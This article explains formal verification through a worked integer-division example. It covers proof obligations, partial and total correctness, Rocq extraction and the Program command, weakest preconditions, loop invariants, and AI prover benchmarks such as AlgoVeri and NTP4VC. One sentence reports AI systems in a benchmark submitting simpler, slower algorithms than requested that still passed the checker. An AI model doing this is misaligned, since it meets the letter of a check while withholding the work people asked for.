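# When code checked against a formal specification counts as verified, and which proof obligations stay open

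## What it means to check code against a specification

Formal verification of software means proving, with a proof that a machine can check, that a program meets its formal specification, which states in logic what the program must do. The idea dates from the 1960s. Because the proofs take a great deal of expert labour, formal verification still protects only a narrow set of high-stakes components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*).

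Most people learn that code has been checked against a specification from a tool's report of success. In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, two blue ticks appear in the margin beside a theorem. In SPARK, a subset of the Ada language meant for formal verification, the "Unproved" column of a summary table is empty, as AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* explains. According to Lean's reference manual, the ticks mean that Lean has accepted a proof of that particular statement, and that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The manual adds that Lean cannot establish whether the statement is the one somebody intended. This guarantee is narrower than the word "verified" suggests to most people, and specialists disagree about when code should be called verified.

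### The contract, with division as the example

A specification usually consists of a precondition, which must be true of the inputs before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true of the results when it finishes. In *Getting Started with Dafny*, a tutorial for a language with a built-in verifier, Koenig and Leino explain that whoever calls the program must make the precondition true, while whoever writes it may assume the precondition and must ensure the postcondition.

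Take division of natural numbers with remainder:

- Precondition: a and b are natural numbers, and b is greater than 0.
- Postcondition: the program returns natural numbers q and r such that a = b·q + r and r < b.

For 17 and 5 the answer is q = 3 and r = 2, and no other pair of natural numbers fits. Over the integers, 17 is also 5·4 + (−3), and −3 is less than 5, so a program that returned 4 and −3 would satisfy the two formulas. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* states the problem over the integers for the Why3 verifier, so it has to include the condition 0 ≤ r explicitly.

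Here is a program that meets the specification. It subtracts b from a until it can subtract no more, and counts the subtractions:

```
q := 0;  r := a;
while r >= b do
    r := r - b;
    q := q + 1
```

When 17 is divided by 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q rises from 0 to 3. The method is slow but short. Hoare used it in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) as the worked example for a new way of reasoning about programs.

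If the loop condition is `r > b` instead of `r >= b`, the program still returns the same result for 17 and 5. For 15 and 5, however, the loop stops too early, at r = 5, and the program returns q = 2 with remainder 5. The equation still holds, since 15 = 5·2 + 5, but the remainder is not less than the divisor, so the program does not meet the specification.

### One input, or every permitted input

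The faulty program gives a wrong answer only when a is a positive multiple of b. With b fixed at 10 and a running from 0 to 99, it is right 91 times out of 100. A tester who tries 17 by 5, 23 by 4, 100 by 7 and 0 by 3 will not find the fault. In 1969 Hoare described how a programmer tries a program on particular cases and, after a reasonably wide variety of successes, believes that it will always work. But each test covers only one input, and if a and b are 64-bit numbers, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ permitted pairs, which is too many to test.

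A proof covers all of them because it doesn't depend on particular values of a and b. The claim that a program meets its specification breaks down into separate logical statements, called proof obligations or, in many tools, "verification conditions." The next section works through the procedure for producing them. If every obligation is true, the program meets its specification.

One obligation for division concerns the end of the loop, where the postcondition requires r < b. The correct program leaves its loop when `r >= b` is false, so the obligation is to prove that if r ≥ b is false, then r < b. This is true of any two numbers. The faulty program leaves its loop when `r > b` is false, so its obligation is to prove that if r ≤ b, then r < b. This is false when r = b, so the error can be found without guessing that 15 and 5 are worth testing.

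A checker is a tool that accepts or rejects proofs. To discharge an obligation is to prove it in a form that the checker accepts. An obligation is open if nobody has proved or refuted it, even if nobody has noticed it.

Checkers also fail differently from tests. A failed test shows that the program is wrong, provided the expected answer was right, while a passed test is weak evidence that the program is correct. When a checker accepts a program, the result applies to every permitted input, but a rejection is ambiguous. According to Koenig and Leino, its two main causes are a real mismatch between the program and its annotations, and a true statement that the tool could not prove. Annotations are logical statements attached to the code, some as part of the specification and others only to help the proof along. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms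 for AI systems that write verified code, counts a correct program as a failure if one needed annotation is missing.

The proof covers only permitted inputs. If someone calls the division program with b = 0, it subtracts zero forever. The proof still holds, because the precondition excludes b = 0 and the caller is responsible for meeting the precondition. When a verified function is part of an otherwise unverified program, someone always still has to check that its callers do so. AdaCore gives two ways: prove the calling code as well, or check the precondition at run time while testing the caller.

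The caller may rely only on the postcondition. Koenig and Leino show this with a method that computes absolute values but whose postcondition guarantees only that the result is not negative. The code returns 3 when given 3, but Dafny rejects the caller's assertion that the result is 3, because it uses only the method's contract, not its body, when checking the caller.

### Programs that never finish

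Hoare wrote the link between program and specification as P {Q} R, meaning that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. This does not guarantee that Q completes. Hoare's theorem about division, for example, has no precondition, so it permits division by zero. The theorem is still correct because the program never completes when the divisor is zero, and so never returns a wrong answer.

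This weaker guarantee, called partial correctness, is that the program's result satisfies the postcondition whenever the program terminates. Total correctness adds that the program terminates for every permitted input. A program that only loops forever is therefore partially correct for every specification. Hoare called his theorem a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness, and pointed out that a program can also fail to finish because it runs out of storage, time or number range. Four years later, Manna and Pnueli (1973), in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, extended the method so that one proof could establish both correctness and termination.

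The repair for division is small. Filliâtre requires b > 0 and names r as the loop's variant, a quantity that decreases on every iteration and cannot decrease forever. Filliâtre also transcribes Hoare's original version, which has neither, and marks it with the keyword `diverges` to show that it might not terminate. Anyone reading a success report should look for such markings. Dafny, for example, proves termination by default but lets the programmer exempt particular loops.

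Even total correctness only guarantees that the program finishes eventually. Dividing 10¹⁸ by 1 with the program above takes 10¹⁸ subtractions, or more than thirty years at a billion per second, and the specification allows this. Zhao and colleagues encountered a similar problem when AI systems submitted simpler and slower algorithms than the ones requested, and the checker correctly accepted them.

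### Three strengths of guarantee

So far "the specification" has meant a full description of the right answer, but tools often report success after checking something weaker. SPARK separates three levels of strength more clearly than most tools. Its reference manual, also from AdaCore, distinguishes data-flow analysis, proof of robustness and proof of functional properties.

Data-flow analysis is the weakest check. It shows that the program never reads a variable before giving it a value and accesses shared data only where it is supposed to. It follows the paths through the code and mostly does not track the values of variables. For division, it confirms that q and r have values before the loop uses them.

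Run-time safety is the proof that a program never crashes, overflows or reads out of bounds. In SPARK, the guarantee has one stated exception, running out of memory. It rules out the buffer overflows that attackers use to take control of programs, and AdaCore recommends it as the default target for critical software. A program can be safe in this sense and still give wrong results. The faulty division program is safe because it subtracts b only when r is larger than b, so r never drops below zero and q never grows beyond a. But it reports that 15 divided by 5 is 2 with remainder 5.

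Proving functional correctness means proving that the program returns the result its specification demands for every permitted input. The faulty program fails only at this level. AdaCore describes an intermediate level below it, where engineers prove a few chosen properties, such as that some piece of data always stays consistent, without specifying the whole result. AdaCore says full functional correctness is rarely proved, and usually only for small parts of an application.

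A success report need not show whether the proof covered run-time safety, chosen properties or full functional correctness. In SPARK, the same command-line setting runs the proofs of run-time safety and of chosen properties, and full functional correctness has no setting of its own. The difference depends entirely on what the engineers wrote in the contracts. If a program has no postconditions, an empty "Unproved" column means only that the program will not crash. Zhao and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier benchmarks for AI-written code, where a "success" in one language could be a check that array indices stay in range, while in another it required a full proof of the result.

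### Two families of checker

Checkers come in two families, and they differ in who finds the proof and in what has the last word on it.

In the first family, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof against the rules of a logic. Lean and Rocq (until recently named Coq) work this way. The proof can come from a person, an automated search or a language model, and the kernel checks it the same way. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which presents a system for writing Lean proofs with a language model, explains that the model's unpredictability is acceptable because a small, well-audited checker decides whether its attempts count. A person or program has to supply the whole proof, but Lean shows at each step what remains to be proved and which facts are available to prove it.

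Dafny, Verus, F\*, Why3 and SPARK are solver-backed verifiers. The programmer annotates the program with specifications and loop invariants, and a solver discharges the resulting obligations; *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes Dafny, F\* and Verus this way. A loop invariant is an annotation that must hold before and after every turn of a loop; for division it would include a = b·q + r. The solver is usually an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a general-purpose program that tries to decide whether formulas about numbers, arrays and the like can be true. Many obligations then need no human attention, but the solver may run forever or return "unknown", and it offers much less help than Lean in finding out why.

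*AlgoVeri* gives some idea of how much solver automation helps, because its specifications match across languages. With up to 15 rounds of repair, the model Gemini-3 Flash got 56% of the algorithms past the checker in Dafny, 26% in Verus and 9% in Lean. These success rates are surely out of date by now, and the ranking varies by model. GPT-5.3 Codex, with 8 rounds, managed 49% in Dafny but did better in Lean (23%) than in solver-backed Verus (14%). Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with Verus to the strict syntax of Rust, the language it verifies, so the type of checker is only part of the explanation. They also see a drawback to Dafny's convenience, because its verdict depends on the soundness of a very large solver with a known history of bugs, while Lean's depends on a small kernel.

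### Four questions for whoever judges the code

Someone who has to decide what a success report is worth, for the division program or for an operating-system kernel, needs answers to four questions:

1. Does every proof obligation have a proof, or are some still open?
2. Did anyone skip an obligation? Checkers commonly have a command for accepting a statement without proof, and a statement accepted in this way is an admitted obligation.
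3. Does the specification demand what people actually wanted from the program?
4. What has to be right outside the proof, from the checker to the machine that runs the code, for the proof to tell us anything about the running program?

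## From a proof to a program, and from a program back to a proof

Checking that every proof obligation has a proof requires a full list of the obligations. One way to get that list is to treat the program as a proof with missing pieces, which are the obligations. This works because programs and proofs correspond closely, in both directions.

### A proof with a program inside it

As a theorem, the division specification reads: for all natural numbers a and b with b > 0, there are natural numbers q and r such that a = b·q + r and r < b. It has a short proof by induction, in which one assumes that the theorem holds for every number smaller than a and then proves it for a:

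- If a < b, take q = 0 and r = a.
- If a ≥ b, then a − b is smaller than a, so by assumption there are q′ and r such that a − b = b·q′ + r and r < b. Take q = q′ + 1 and keep the same r.

For 17 and 5, the proof reduces 17 to 12, then 7, then 2. Since 2 < 5, q = 0 and r = 2 for the last case, and q then becomes 1, 2 and 3 for 7, 12 and 17. So the proof contains a way to compute the answer. Its case split is an `if`, its use of the induction assumption is a recursive call, and its values for q and r are the results.

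Logicians call such proofs constructive. A proof by contradiction would instead assume that no suitable q and r exist and derive a contradiction. Most mathematicians would accept this as proof that q and r exist, but it need not show how to find them. In general, a constructive proof that every x of type A has a y of type B satisfying some relation R(x, y) defines a computable function from A to B (Prost 1995, *Marking techniques for extraction*).

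The correspondence goes beyond existence theorems. As Letouzey (2004) recounts in *Certified functional programming*, Haskell Curry noticed in 1958 that the types of a simple functional language behave like logical formulas. A proof that A implies B is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B, so it corresponds to a function from A to B. William Howard extended the idea in 1969 to statements with "for all" and "there exists." A proof that some x has property P then becomes a pair of x and a proof that P holds for x. Rocq builds directly on this correspondence and stores every proof as a program.

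Letouzey also relates this to Hoare's method, which starts with a program and adds a precondition P and a postcondition Q. Here, one first proves that for every x satisfying P(x) there is a y satisfying Q(x, y), then extracts the program from the proof.

Taken literally, however, the correspondence gives that program more inputs and outputs than anyone wants. To divide 17 by 5, it takes both numbers and a proof that 5 > 0. It returns the quotient 3, the remainder 2, a proof that 17 = 5·3 + 2 and a proof that 2 < 5.

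### Erasing the logical parts

Extraction removes the certificates and leaves an ordinary program. The certificates don't change the answer, but they make the program larger and slower. In *Extraction de programmes dans le calcul des constructions*, Paulin-Mohring (1989) worked out the theory of extraction for the predecessor of Rocq's current logic.

The hard part is deciding what to remove. Paulin-Mohring let the user mark it. Rocq has one universe of types called Prop, for purely logical statements, and another called Set, for data and for statements with computational content. Extraction erases whatever belongs to Prop and keeps whatever belongs to Set. This is safe because, with a few narrow exceptions, the type system prevents a computation in Set from depending on the result of anything in Prop. Other researchers preferred to analyze the finished proof and remove whatever had no effect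 on the result, an approach that Prost traces from Goad and Takayama to Berardi and Boerio.

The wording of a theorem matters because it determines what extraction keeps. Rocq has two ways to state that some x has property P. The statement ∃x, P(x) is in Prop, so extraction erases all of it, including x. The statement { x | P(x) } is in Set, so extraction keeps x and erases only the proof of P(x). Both express the same mathematical fact, but stating the division theorem with ∃ leaves no program to extract. The same choice applies to the test inside the program. Extraction erases a proof of "b ≤ a or a < b" if it is stated in Prop, but if it is stated in Set, extraction keeps a true or false value on which the program can branch.

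Here is the division program before erasure, in informal notation. Each pair of braces stands for a proof of the statement inside it.

```
div b {b > 0} a =
    if b <= a then
        let (q, r, {a - b = b*q + r}, {r < b})
              = div b {b > 0} (a - b)          {a - b < a}
        in (q + 1, r, {a = b*(q + 1) + r}, {r < b})
    else
        (0, a, {a = b*0 + a}, {a < b})
```

After erasure, this remains:

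```
div b a =
    if b <= a then
        let (q, r) = div b (a - b)
        in (q + 1, r)
    else
        (0, a)
```

Rocq's real output is close to this. In *Program extraction*, Filliâtre and Letouzey take the division theorem from the standard library, extract it to the functional language OCaml, and run the resulting program on 173 and 15. It returns the quotient 11 and the remainder 8.

A constructive proof may yield a program that nobody can use. Researchers at Nijmegen proved the fundamental theorem of algebra constructively in Rocq, and a constructive proof that a polynomial has a root should contain a way to compute one. But every attempt to approximate roots by running the extracted program had failed when Letouzey surveyed the extraction tool in *Extraction in Coq*. Even a proof written with a program in mind can extract badly. *Verified Purely Functional Catenable Real-Time Deques*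 (2025) presents a double-ended queue with a Rocq proof of correctness. Extraction erased all the proofs, yet the extracted code ran about 300 times slower than a hand-written OCaml version in a small benchmark of 500 insertions followed by 500 removals. For practical use, the paper recommends the hand-written version, which was not extracted from the proof.

Extraction also keeps useless parts if they belong to Set. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it can check that the function terminates, so one trick is to give the division of a by b an extra argument, a counter that starts at a and drops by 1 with each call. When b > 0, the counter never affects the answer, but it stays in the extracted program because it is a number and so belongs to Set. Letouzey points out that a tool could not simply remove it, because that would change what happens at b = 0. Dividing 5 by 0 gives 5 with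 the counter but runs forever without it.

### What becomes of the precondition

Both versions are correct because the theorem doesn't cover b = 0. The difference never matters inside Rocq, because the checker accepts a call to `div` only with a proof that the divisor is positive.

The extracted function takes two plain numbers, so an OCaml programmer can call it with b = 0, and it then runs forever, as the loop version does. Filliâtre and Letouzey note briefly in their manual that anyone who calls an extracted function by hand should give it arguments "of the right shape (from the Coq point-of-view)."

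*Gradual Certified Programming in Coq* (2015) makes the same point with a division function whose second argument has a subset type. A subset type such as { n | n > 0 } contains numbers paired with proofs that they are positive. After extraction, the argument is an ordinary integer, and the function does not check that it is positive. The paper proposes a version that checks this at run time. The check adds one comparison per call, and a caller that passes a non-positive number gets an error instead of an endless loop.

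Besides looping forever, extracted code can raise an exception. Proofs often handle a case by showing that it cannot arise, and an exception is all the extracted program can produce if it reaches that case. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), which examines a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified in Rocq, describes how outside code can make extracted code reach such cases. This again happens because a number with a proof attached and a bare number have the same type after extraction.

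So if a larger, unverified program calls the verified division function, b > 0 is an open obligation at every call. No tool lists these obligations, because extraction has erased the statement that would generate them.

The extraction tool also has to handle erased preconditions carefully. Suppose that `div` takes its two numbers first and the proof that the divisor is not zero last. In Rocq, `div 0 0` is then a valid expression: a function that takes a proof that 0 ≠ 0. No such proof exists, so the division never runs. If extraction simply deleted the proof argument, `div 0 0` would run forever. Earlier versions of the tool did delete logical arguments, and some of the programs they produced crashed or ran forever. Letouzey's version instead wraps the expression in a function that takes a dummy argument.

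### Running the process backward

With extraction, programmers write a proof and get their program as a by-product. In *The Program Tactic*, Parent calls this very awkward because users had to understand the extraction mechanism in detail to steer the proof toward the algorithm they wanted.

Division shows the problem, because another valid proof of the same theorem goes up from 0 to a in steps of 1. Each step takes the quotient and remainder for a − 1 and adds 1 to the remainder. If the remainder has reached b, the step sets it to 0 and adds 1 to the quotient. The program from this proof takes 17 steps to divide 17 by 5, while the other takes 3 subtractions. Someone who cares which algorithm they get would rather write it directly.

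Catherine Parent, a doctoral student of Paulin-Mohring's, therefore took up the inverse problem in the early 1990s. She asked whether a tool, given a program and a specification, could rebuild a proof of the specification from which extraction would give back that program.

No tool can recover a proof from every program fully automatically. The program leaves out the logical parts of the proof. For example, `(0, a)` doesn't include the proof that a = b·0 + a. Many proofs also erase to the same program. The division program can be extracted from a proof of the full theorem or of a weaker one that states only a = b·q + r, so the program alone doesn't determine which statement each of its parts should prove. Even when the statements are fixed, finding their proofs is undecidable in general. A specification may include any statement of arithmetic, such as that some polynomial equation has no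 solution in the natural numbers, and no algorithm can settle all statements of that kind.

Barras and Bernardo found the same limit in a language that leaves the logical parts of a program implicit. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a program in that language has the type claimed for it. They therefore used a more verbose variant, in which programmers annotate programs with proofs and extraction removes the proofs.

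Parent's tool does the mechanical part of the reconstruction and leaves the rest to the user. Coq's *Using Program*, a section of the manual from the years when the tool was current, describes the steps:

1. The user states the specification as a goal and attaches the program to it.
2. The tool looks at the outermost construct of the program and makes the corresponding proof step. An `if` becomes a case split, and a recursive function becomes an induction.
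3. This step breaks the goal into smaller goals. If a smaller goal has computational content, the tool attaches the matching piece of the program to it and repeats the process.
4. If a smaller goal is purely logical, no piece of the program matches it. It is a proof obligation.

By the tool's definition, its own work is finished when only logical goals are left. It then tries a simple automatic prover on them, and the user has to prove any that remain.

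Before any of this can start, the program and the specification must fit together, a condition Parent called coherence. In the simplest case, checking this means erasing the logical parts of the specification and comparing what is left with the program's type. For the division specification, what is left is "takes two natural numbers and returns two natural numbers." A program that returns only the quotient does not fit, so the tool rejects it before producing any obligations.

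Coherence is a weak condition, though. A program that always returns (0, a) is coherent with the division specification, but it fails later because one of its proof obligations is a < b for arbitrary a and b, which is false.

Programs in Parent's system can also contain annotations, much like the assertions in Hoare's logic. An annotation on an inner part of a program gives the statement that part has to prove, which a program without annotations leaves undetermined. Ordinary extraction would erase the annotations along with the other logical content. Parent therefore defined another erasure function, weak extraction, and used it to define coherence between a specification and an annotated program. When the two are coherent, the tool can rebuild the skeleton of the proof and list the obligations left to prove.

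### The obligations for division

Coq's *Examples*, from the same manual, runs the tool on this chapter's division program. If a is less than b, the program returns (0, a). Otherwise, it divides a − b by b and adds 1 to the quotient. The tool generates six obligations. In the table, q and r are the quotient and remainder returned by the recursive call.

| Part of the program | What one may assume | What one must prove |
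|---|---|---|
| Base case | a < b | a = b·0 + a |
| Base case | a < b | a < b |
| Recursive case | b ≤ a, a − b = b·q + r, r < b | a = b·(q + 1) + r |
| Recursive case | b ≤ a, a − b = b·q + r, r < b | r < b |
| Termination | b > 0, b ≤ a | a − b < a |
| Termination | nothing | natural numbers cannot decrease forever |

The automatic prover discharged both obligations for the base case, as well as r < b in the recursive case. The user had to prove the equation for the recursive case and both termination obligations, none of which is hard.

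The equation follows from the result of the recursive call:

b·(q + 1) + r = (b·q + r) + b = (a − b) + b = a

The last step needs the assumption b ≤ a, which comes from the program's test. Without this assumption, the obligation would be false. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and adding 5 back gives 5 instead of 3.

If the programmer forgets to add 1 to q, only this equation changes. It becomes a = b·q + r. Since b·q + r equals a − b, this requires a = a − b, which is impossible when b > 0 and b ≤ a. The other five obligations still hold, so the one that fails points to the faulty line.

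*Theorem Provers* (2025) explains that Rocq requires a proof of termination for every function. Dafny lets the programmer exempt a loop, but Rocq can't allow this because its programs are also its proofs. A function that only calls itself could have any result type, so under the correspondence between types and statements, it would count as a proof of every statement, including false ones.

Division terminates because each recursive call gets a smaller number, and natural numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever. The proof obligation is a − b < a, which holds because b is positive and at most a. Without the precondition b > 0, the obligation is false, not just open, because b = 0 would require a < a.

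The other five obligations in the table do not use b > 0, so they also hold for b = 0. This is why Hoare's theorem, which did not cover termination, needed no precondition.

In this program, the divisor b stays the same throughout the recursion. If the recursive call used a different divisor, it would add an obligation to prove that the new divisor is positive.

### What people have to supply

Division needed only one hint from the user, that the recursion decreases along the ordinary ordering of numbers. It also relied on an earlier proof that the comparison function returns true when b ≤ a and false when b > a, which let the tool add the right assumption to each branch.

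The manual's insertion sort, by contrast, uses a comparison function that returns only true or false and has no specification. The tool cannot determine anything about the order of two numbers from a result of "true," so the user has to annotate the test with its meaning and then prove that the comparison function satisfies the annotation. After that, eight obligations remain, all of which the user must prove.

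Quicksort takes more planning. It picks an element of the list, splits the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after it, and sorts each part recursively. Its specification requires only that the output be a sorted rearrangement of the input. But the proof depends on facts about the splitting function: it puts each element in the correct part, it neither loses nor adds any, and both parts are shorter than the original list. The fact about length is needed only to show that the recursion terminates. A person had to think of these facts, write them down as the splitting function's specification and prove them before the tool could reduce quicksort to three obligations, which it left to the user.

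The tool can get stuck on mutually recursive functions when one of them lacks a specification. In the manual's example, one function computes the size of a tree, another computes the size of a forest, and each calls the other. The user's specification covers only the tree function, and the tool cannot derive one for the forest function. Once the user adds it as a one-line annotation, the tool proves everything automatically.

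People supply inner specifications, lemmas about helper functions, and reasons for termination. In a language with loops, the loop invariant serves as the inner specification. These are rarely deep, but they are not in the program, and the tool has no general way to infer them.

### Rocq's Program command, and PVS

Current versions of Rocq no longer include Parent's tool. Matthieu Sozeau wrote the present command for the same job, also called Program, and describes it as a dual of extraction. Letouzey calls Sozeau's command a sort of "anti-extraction" in the spirit of Parent's work.

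The Program command uses a programming language called Russell, in which a plain number can be used where a subset type requires a number with a proof. Sozeau's *Program-ing in Coq* describes the method in three steps. First, Russell's type checker checks the code without checking whether the required properties hold, which makes type checking decidable. Program then translates the code into a Rocq term with a hole for each missing proof, and finally turns each hole into an obligation. When a number with a proof is used as a plain number, there is nothing to prove, and Program drops the proof.

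Letouzey writes division this way, as the ordinary recursive algorithm. It returns only the quotient z, with the postcondition z·b ≤ a < (z + 1)·b. The user has to prove two obligations, a − b < a for termination and the postcondition itself. Each proof takes a few words of script that call a procedure for linear arithmetic. Extraction then produces the same OCaml code as it does from a version Letouzey built by hand as a proof.

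The number of obligations is a poor measure of how much somebody has proved, so two obligations here and six before do not mean that Letouzey proved less about the algorithm. The specifications differ, and Program shows only the obligations it cannot discharge automatically. The number also depends on the termination argument. In the manual's example of a function that halves a number, Rocq leaves four obligations if it can establish automatically that the recursion terminates. If the user instead supplies a quantity that decreases, Program generates six obligations for the same algorithm and discharges one automatically.

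In each branch of a pattern match, Program adds the fact that led to that branch as an assumption, but it does not do this for an ordinary `if` with a true-or-false test. A programmer who writes division with the plain test `b <= a` will therefore get the obligation a − b < a without the assumption that b ≤ a. This obligation is false when, for example, a is 0 and b is 5, because a − b is then 0, which is not less than 0. Nobody can prove the obligation as it stands, even though the program is correct. The manual's remedy is to convert the test result into one that carries a proof.

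Program adds the finished function to Rocq's environment only when no obligations remain. But `Admit Obligations` accepts all the remaining ones without proof, so the function's existence doesn't show that somebody proved them.

Another Rocq command, Function, separates the correctness proof from the definition. As Letouzey explains, the user defines division as a plain function from numbers to a number, and the only proof obligation is termination. The user can prove afterward, as a separate theorem, that the result is correct. This makes the function easier to reason about, but Rocq will accept the definition even if nobody has stated any property of the quotient.

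Sozeau took the idea of generating obligations during type checking from PVS, another proof assistant. PVS also has subset types, and its type checker generates type-correctness conditions, or TCCs. If the divisor of `div` has type { n | n > 0 } and another function calls `div` with c − d as the divisor, the type checker generates the condition c − d > 0, which must be proved from whatever is known at that point, perhaps that d < c. This is the caller's obligation that disappears when an unverified OCaml program calls extracted code.

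*Preuves Constructives* (Paulin-Mohring, Werner and colleagues, 2004) notes that proofs are not objects of the logic in PVS. A type-correctness condition (TCC) in PVS is a separate theorem that accompanies the program, whereas in Rocq the proof becomes part of the term that the kernel checks.

### Building the program and the proof together

Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger took a different approach in 1980, called deductive synthesis, which derives the program from a proof. A theorem prover tries to prove the specification as a theorem, and each proof step also builds part of the program. A case split introduces an `if`, and an induction introduces a recursive call. Nuprl, a proof assistant from Cornell, can work in a similar way, using procedures called tactics to search for the proof. Eaton (1995) states in *Program Synthesis* that the resulting program meets the specification if the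 proof is complete. This condition matters because Nuprl can extract a program as soon as a tactic has produced the executable parts of a proof. For division, those parts are the case split, the recursive call and the numbers to return. A tactic could supply them and skip all the arithmetic in the proof, and the extracted program would run and divide 17 by 5 correctly while its proof obligations were still open.

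## Closing the proof obligations: solvers, people and AI provers

Parent's tool and Rocq's Program command work on recursive functions, but most software uses loops and variables that change while the program runs. For such code, a verifier can compute the proof obligations by working backward from the postcondition.

### Weakest preconditions

Edsger Dijkstra introduced the weakest precondition in 1975. For a piece of code and a condition R, it is the least demanding condition that, if true before the code runs, guarantees that the code finishes with R true. A tool can compute it mechanically for code without loops:

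- For an assignment `x := e`, replace x with e throughout R. If q ≤ 10 has to be true after `q := q + 1`, then q + 1 ≤ 10 has to be true before it.
- For two statements in a row, compute the weakest precondition of the second, then use it as the condition that the first has to achieve.
- For `if t then S else T`, the weakest precondition of S must hold when t is true, and that of T must hold when t is false.

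This doesn't work for loops, because the tool doesn't know how many times a loop will run. Somebody has to supply a loop invariant, and the tool then generates obligations about a single pass through the loop. Here is the division program again:

```
q := 0;  r := a;
while r >= b do
    r := r - b;
    q := q + 1
```

A suitable invariant is a = b·q + r and r ≥ 0. The variables are integers here, so the invariant has to include r ≥ 0 explicitly. When the program divides 17 by 5, (q, r) starts the loop as (0, 17), then becomes (1, 12), (2, 7) and finally (3, 2). Each time, 5·q + r is 17.

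To find out what one pass requires, the tool starts with the invariant and goes backward through the loop body. The last statement, `q := q + 1`, turns the invariant into a = b·(q + 1) + r and r ≥ 0. The statement before it, `r := r - b`, turns that into a = b·(q + 1) + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0. This has to follow from the invariant and the loop condition. The whole program has four obligations:

| Obligation | What one may assume | What one must prove |
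|---|---|---|
| Entry | a ≥ 0, b > 0 | a = b·0 + a and a ≥ 0 |
| Preservation | a = b·q + r, r ≥ 0, r ≥ b | a = b·(q + 1) + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0 |
| Exit | a = b·q + r, r ≥ 0, r < b | a = b·q + r and 0 ≤ r < b |
| Termination | b > 0, r ≥ 0, r ≥ b | r ≥ 0 and r − b < r |

All four obligations are true. In the preservation obligation, b·(q + 1) + (r − b) multiplies out to b·q + r, which is a. In the termination obligation, the variant r drops on every pass because b > 0. The proof can still use b > 0 inside the loop because the loop never changes b.

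Industrial tools automate this on a larger scale. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Frama-C, a verifier for C, translates annotated C code for Why3, which generates the obligations and passes them to automatic provers. Some verifiers instead work forward through the program, using symbols in place of actual values. VeriFast does this for C, Java and Rust but still needs loop invariants.

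### An invariant that is true but too weak

Suppose the programmer writes only r ≥ 0 as the invariant. This is true on every pass, and the obligations for entry, preservation and termination still hold. But the exit obligation is now to prove that a = b·q + r and 0 ≤ r < b, assuming only r ≥ 0 and r < b. Because a and q don't appear in those assumptions, nobody can prove the equation from them. If a = 17, b = 5, q = 0 and r = 2, the assumptions are true and the equation is false.

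The program never reaches that state, because q is always 3 when it divides 17 by 5 and r is 2. But the tool keeps only the invariant from earlier passes through the loop, and the invariant doesn't relate q to anything. The counterexample therefore refutes the formula without showing that the program is wrong. The code is correct, but the tool can't prove that it meets its postcondition until somebody strengthens the invariant.

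Keeping the equation but dropping r ≥ 0 doesn't work either, because it would allow q = 4 and r = −3 when dividing 17 by 5.

A weak invariant can also block a proof of run-time safety. If q is a 64-bit number, `q := q + 1` adds an obligation to prove that q + 1 still fits in 64 bits. The invariant r ≥ 0 puts no upper limit on q, so this obligation stays open too. The invariant q + r ≤ a would be enough, because r is at least 1 whenever the loop body runs, so q + 1 ≤ a. Even a proof that covers only overflow needs an invariant that relates q to a.

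### Proved, refuted or unknown

An attempt to prove an obligation can end in a proof that the checker accepts, a counterexample, or a result of "unknown" if the prover gives up or runs out of time.

A counterexample may describe a state that the program never reaches, so it needs checking. One way is to run the program on the counterexample's inputs. For the faulty division program, whose loop condition is `r > b`, the counterexample is a = 15, b = 5, q = 2 and r = 5. The program does end in that state when run on 15 and 5, so either the code or the specification has to change. The counterexample for the weak invariant has q = 0, but running the program on 17 and 5 gives q = 3, so the invariant is probably at fault.

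No prover can eliminate "unknown" results, since no algorithm can settle every statement of arithmetic. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Some restricted kinds of formula have a procedure that always gives an answer, including formulas in which integers can be added, compared and multiplied by constants, but not by each other. The division invariant falls outside this kind because it contains b·q. A solver can still prove the preservation obligation, since after multiplying out it can treat b·q as a single unknown number.

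More time or a better prover will settle some of the unknown cases, so anyone judging the code should ask what the team has tried and treat each obligation as open until it is settled. An "unknown" result is weak evidence for or against the code's correctness. Xu and colleagues removed helper annotations, such as lemmas and intermediate assertions, from Why3's example programs. The share of obligations that Why3's strongest automatic strategy could prove fell from about 99% to about 62%. The programs were otherwise the same, so the extra failures came from the missing annotations.

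But an obligation reported as "unknown" can still be false. Xu and colleagues built NTP4VC, a benchmark of 600 obligations from projects that had already passed their verifiers, and considered all 600 provable. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, later ran an AI prover called EasyProver on the Lean versions. It proved 588, refuted 9 and left 3 open.

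### Ways to close an open obligation

If the assumptions leave out something that is true of every pass through the loop, a stronger invariant often solves the problem. If the assumptions are sufficient but the prover can't derive the conclusion from them, it may help to add a lemma, which is a separately proved statement that the prover can use as a step.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that adds an element to the end of a linked list. Its invariant divides the list into the part before the current element, the element itself and the part after it. At the end, the proof has to join two adjacent parts into one list. Proving this seemingly obvious step for lists of any length requires induction, which VeriFast does not do automatically, so the programmer writes a lemma with its own recursive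 proof and calls it where the parts meet. The function has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of these auxiliary annotations.

An unproved obligation can also be sent to a different prover. Why3's strongest strategy tries five automatic provers and needs only one to succeed. If all five fail, someone can move the obligation to Lean, Rocq or another proof assistant and build the proof step by step. A programmer can also rewrite the code to make it easier to prove, though this may make it slower.

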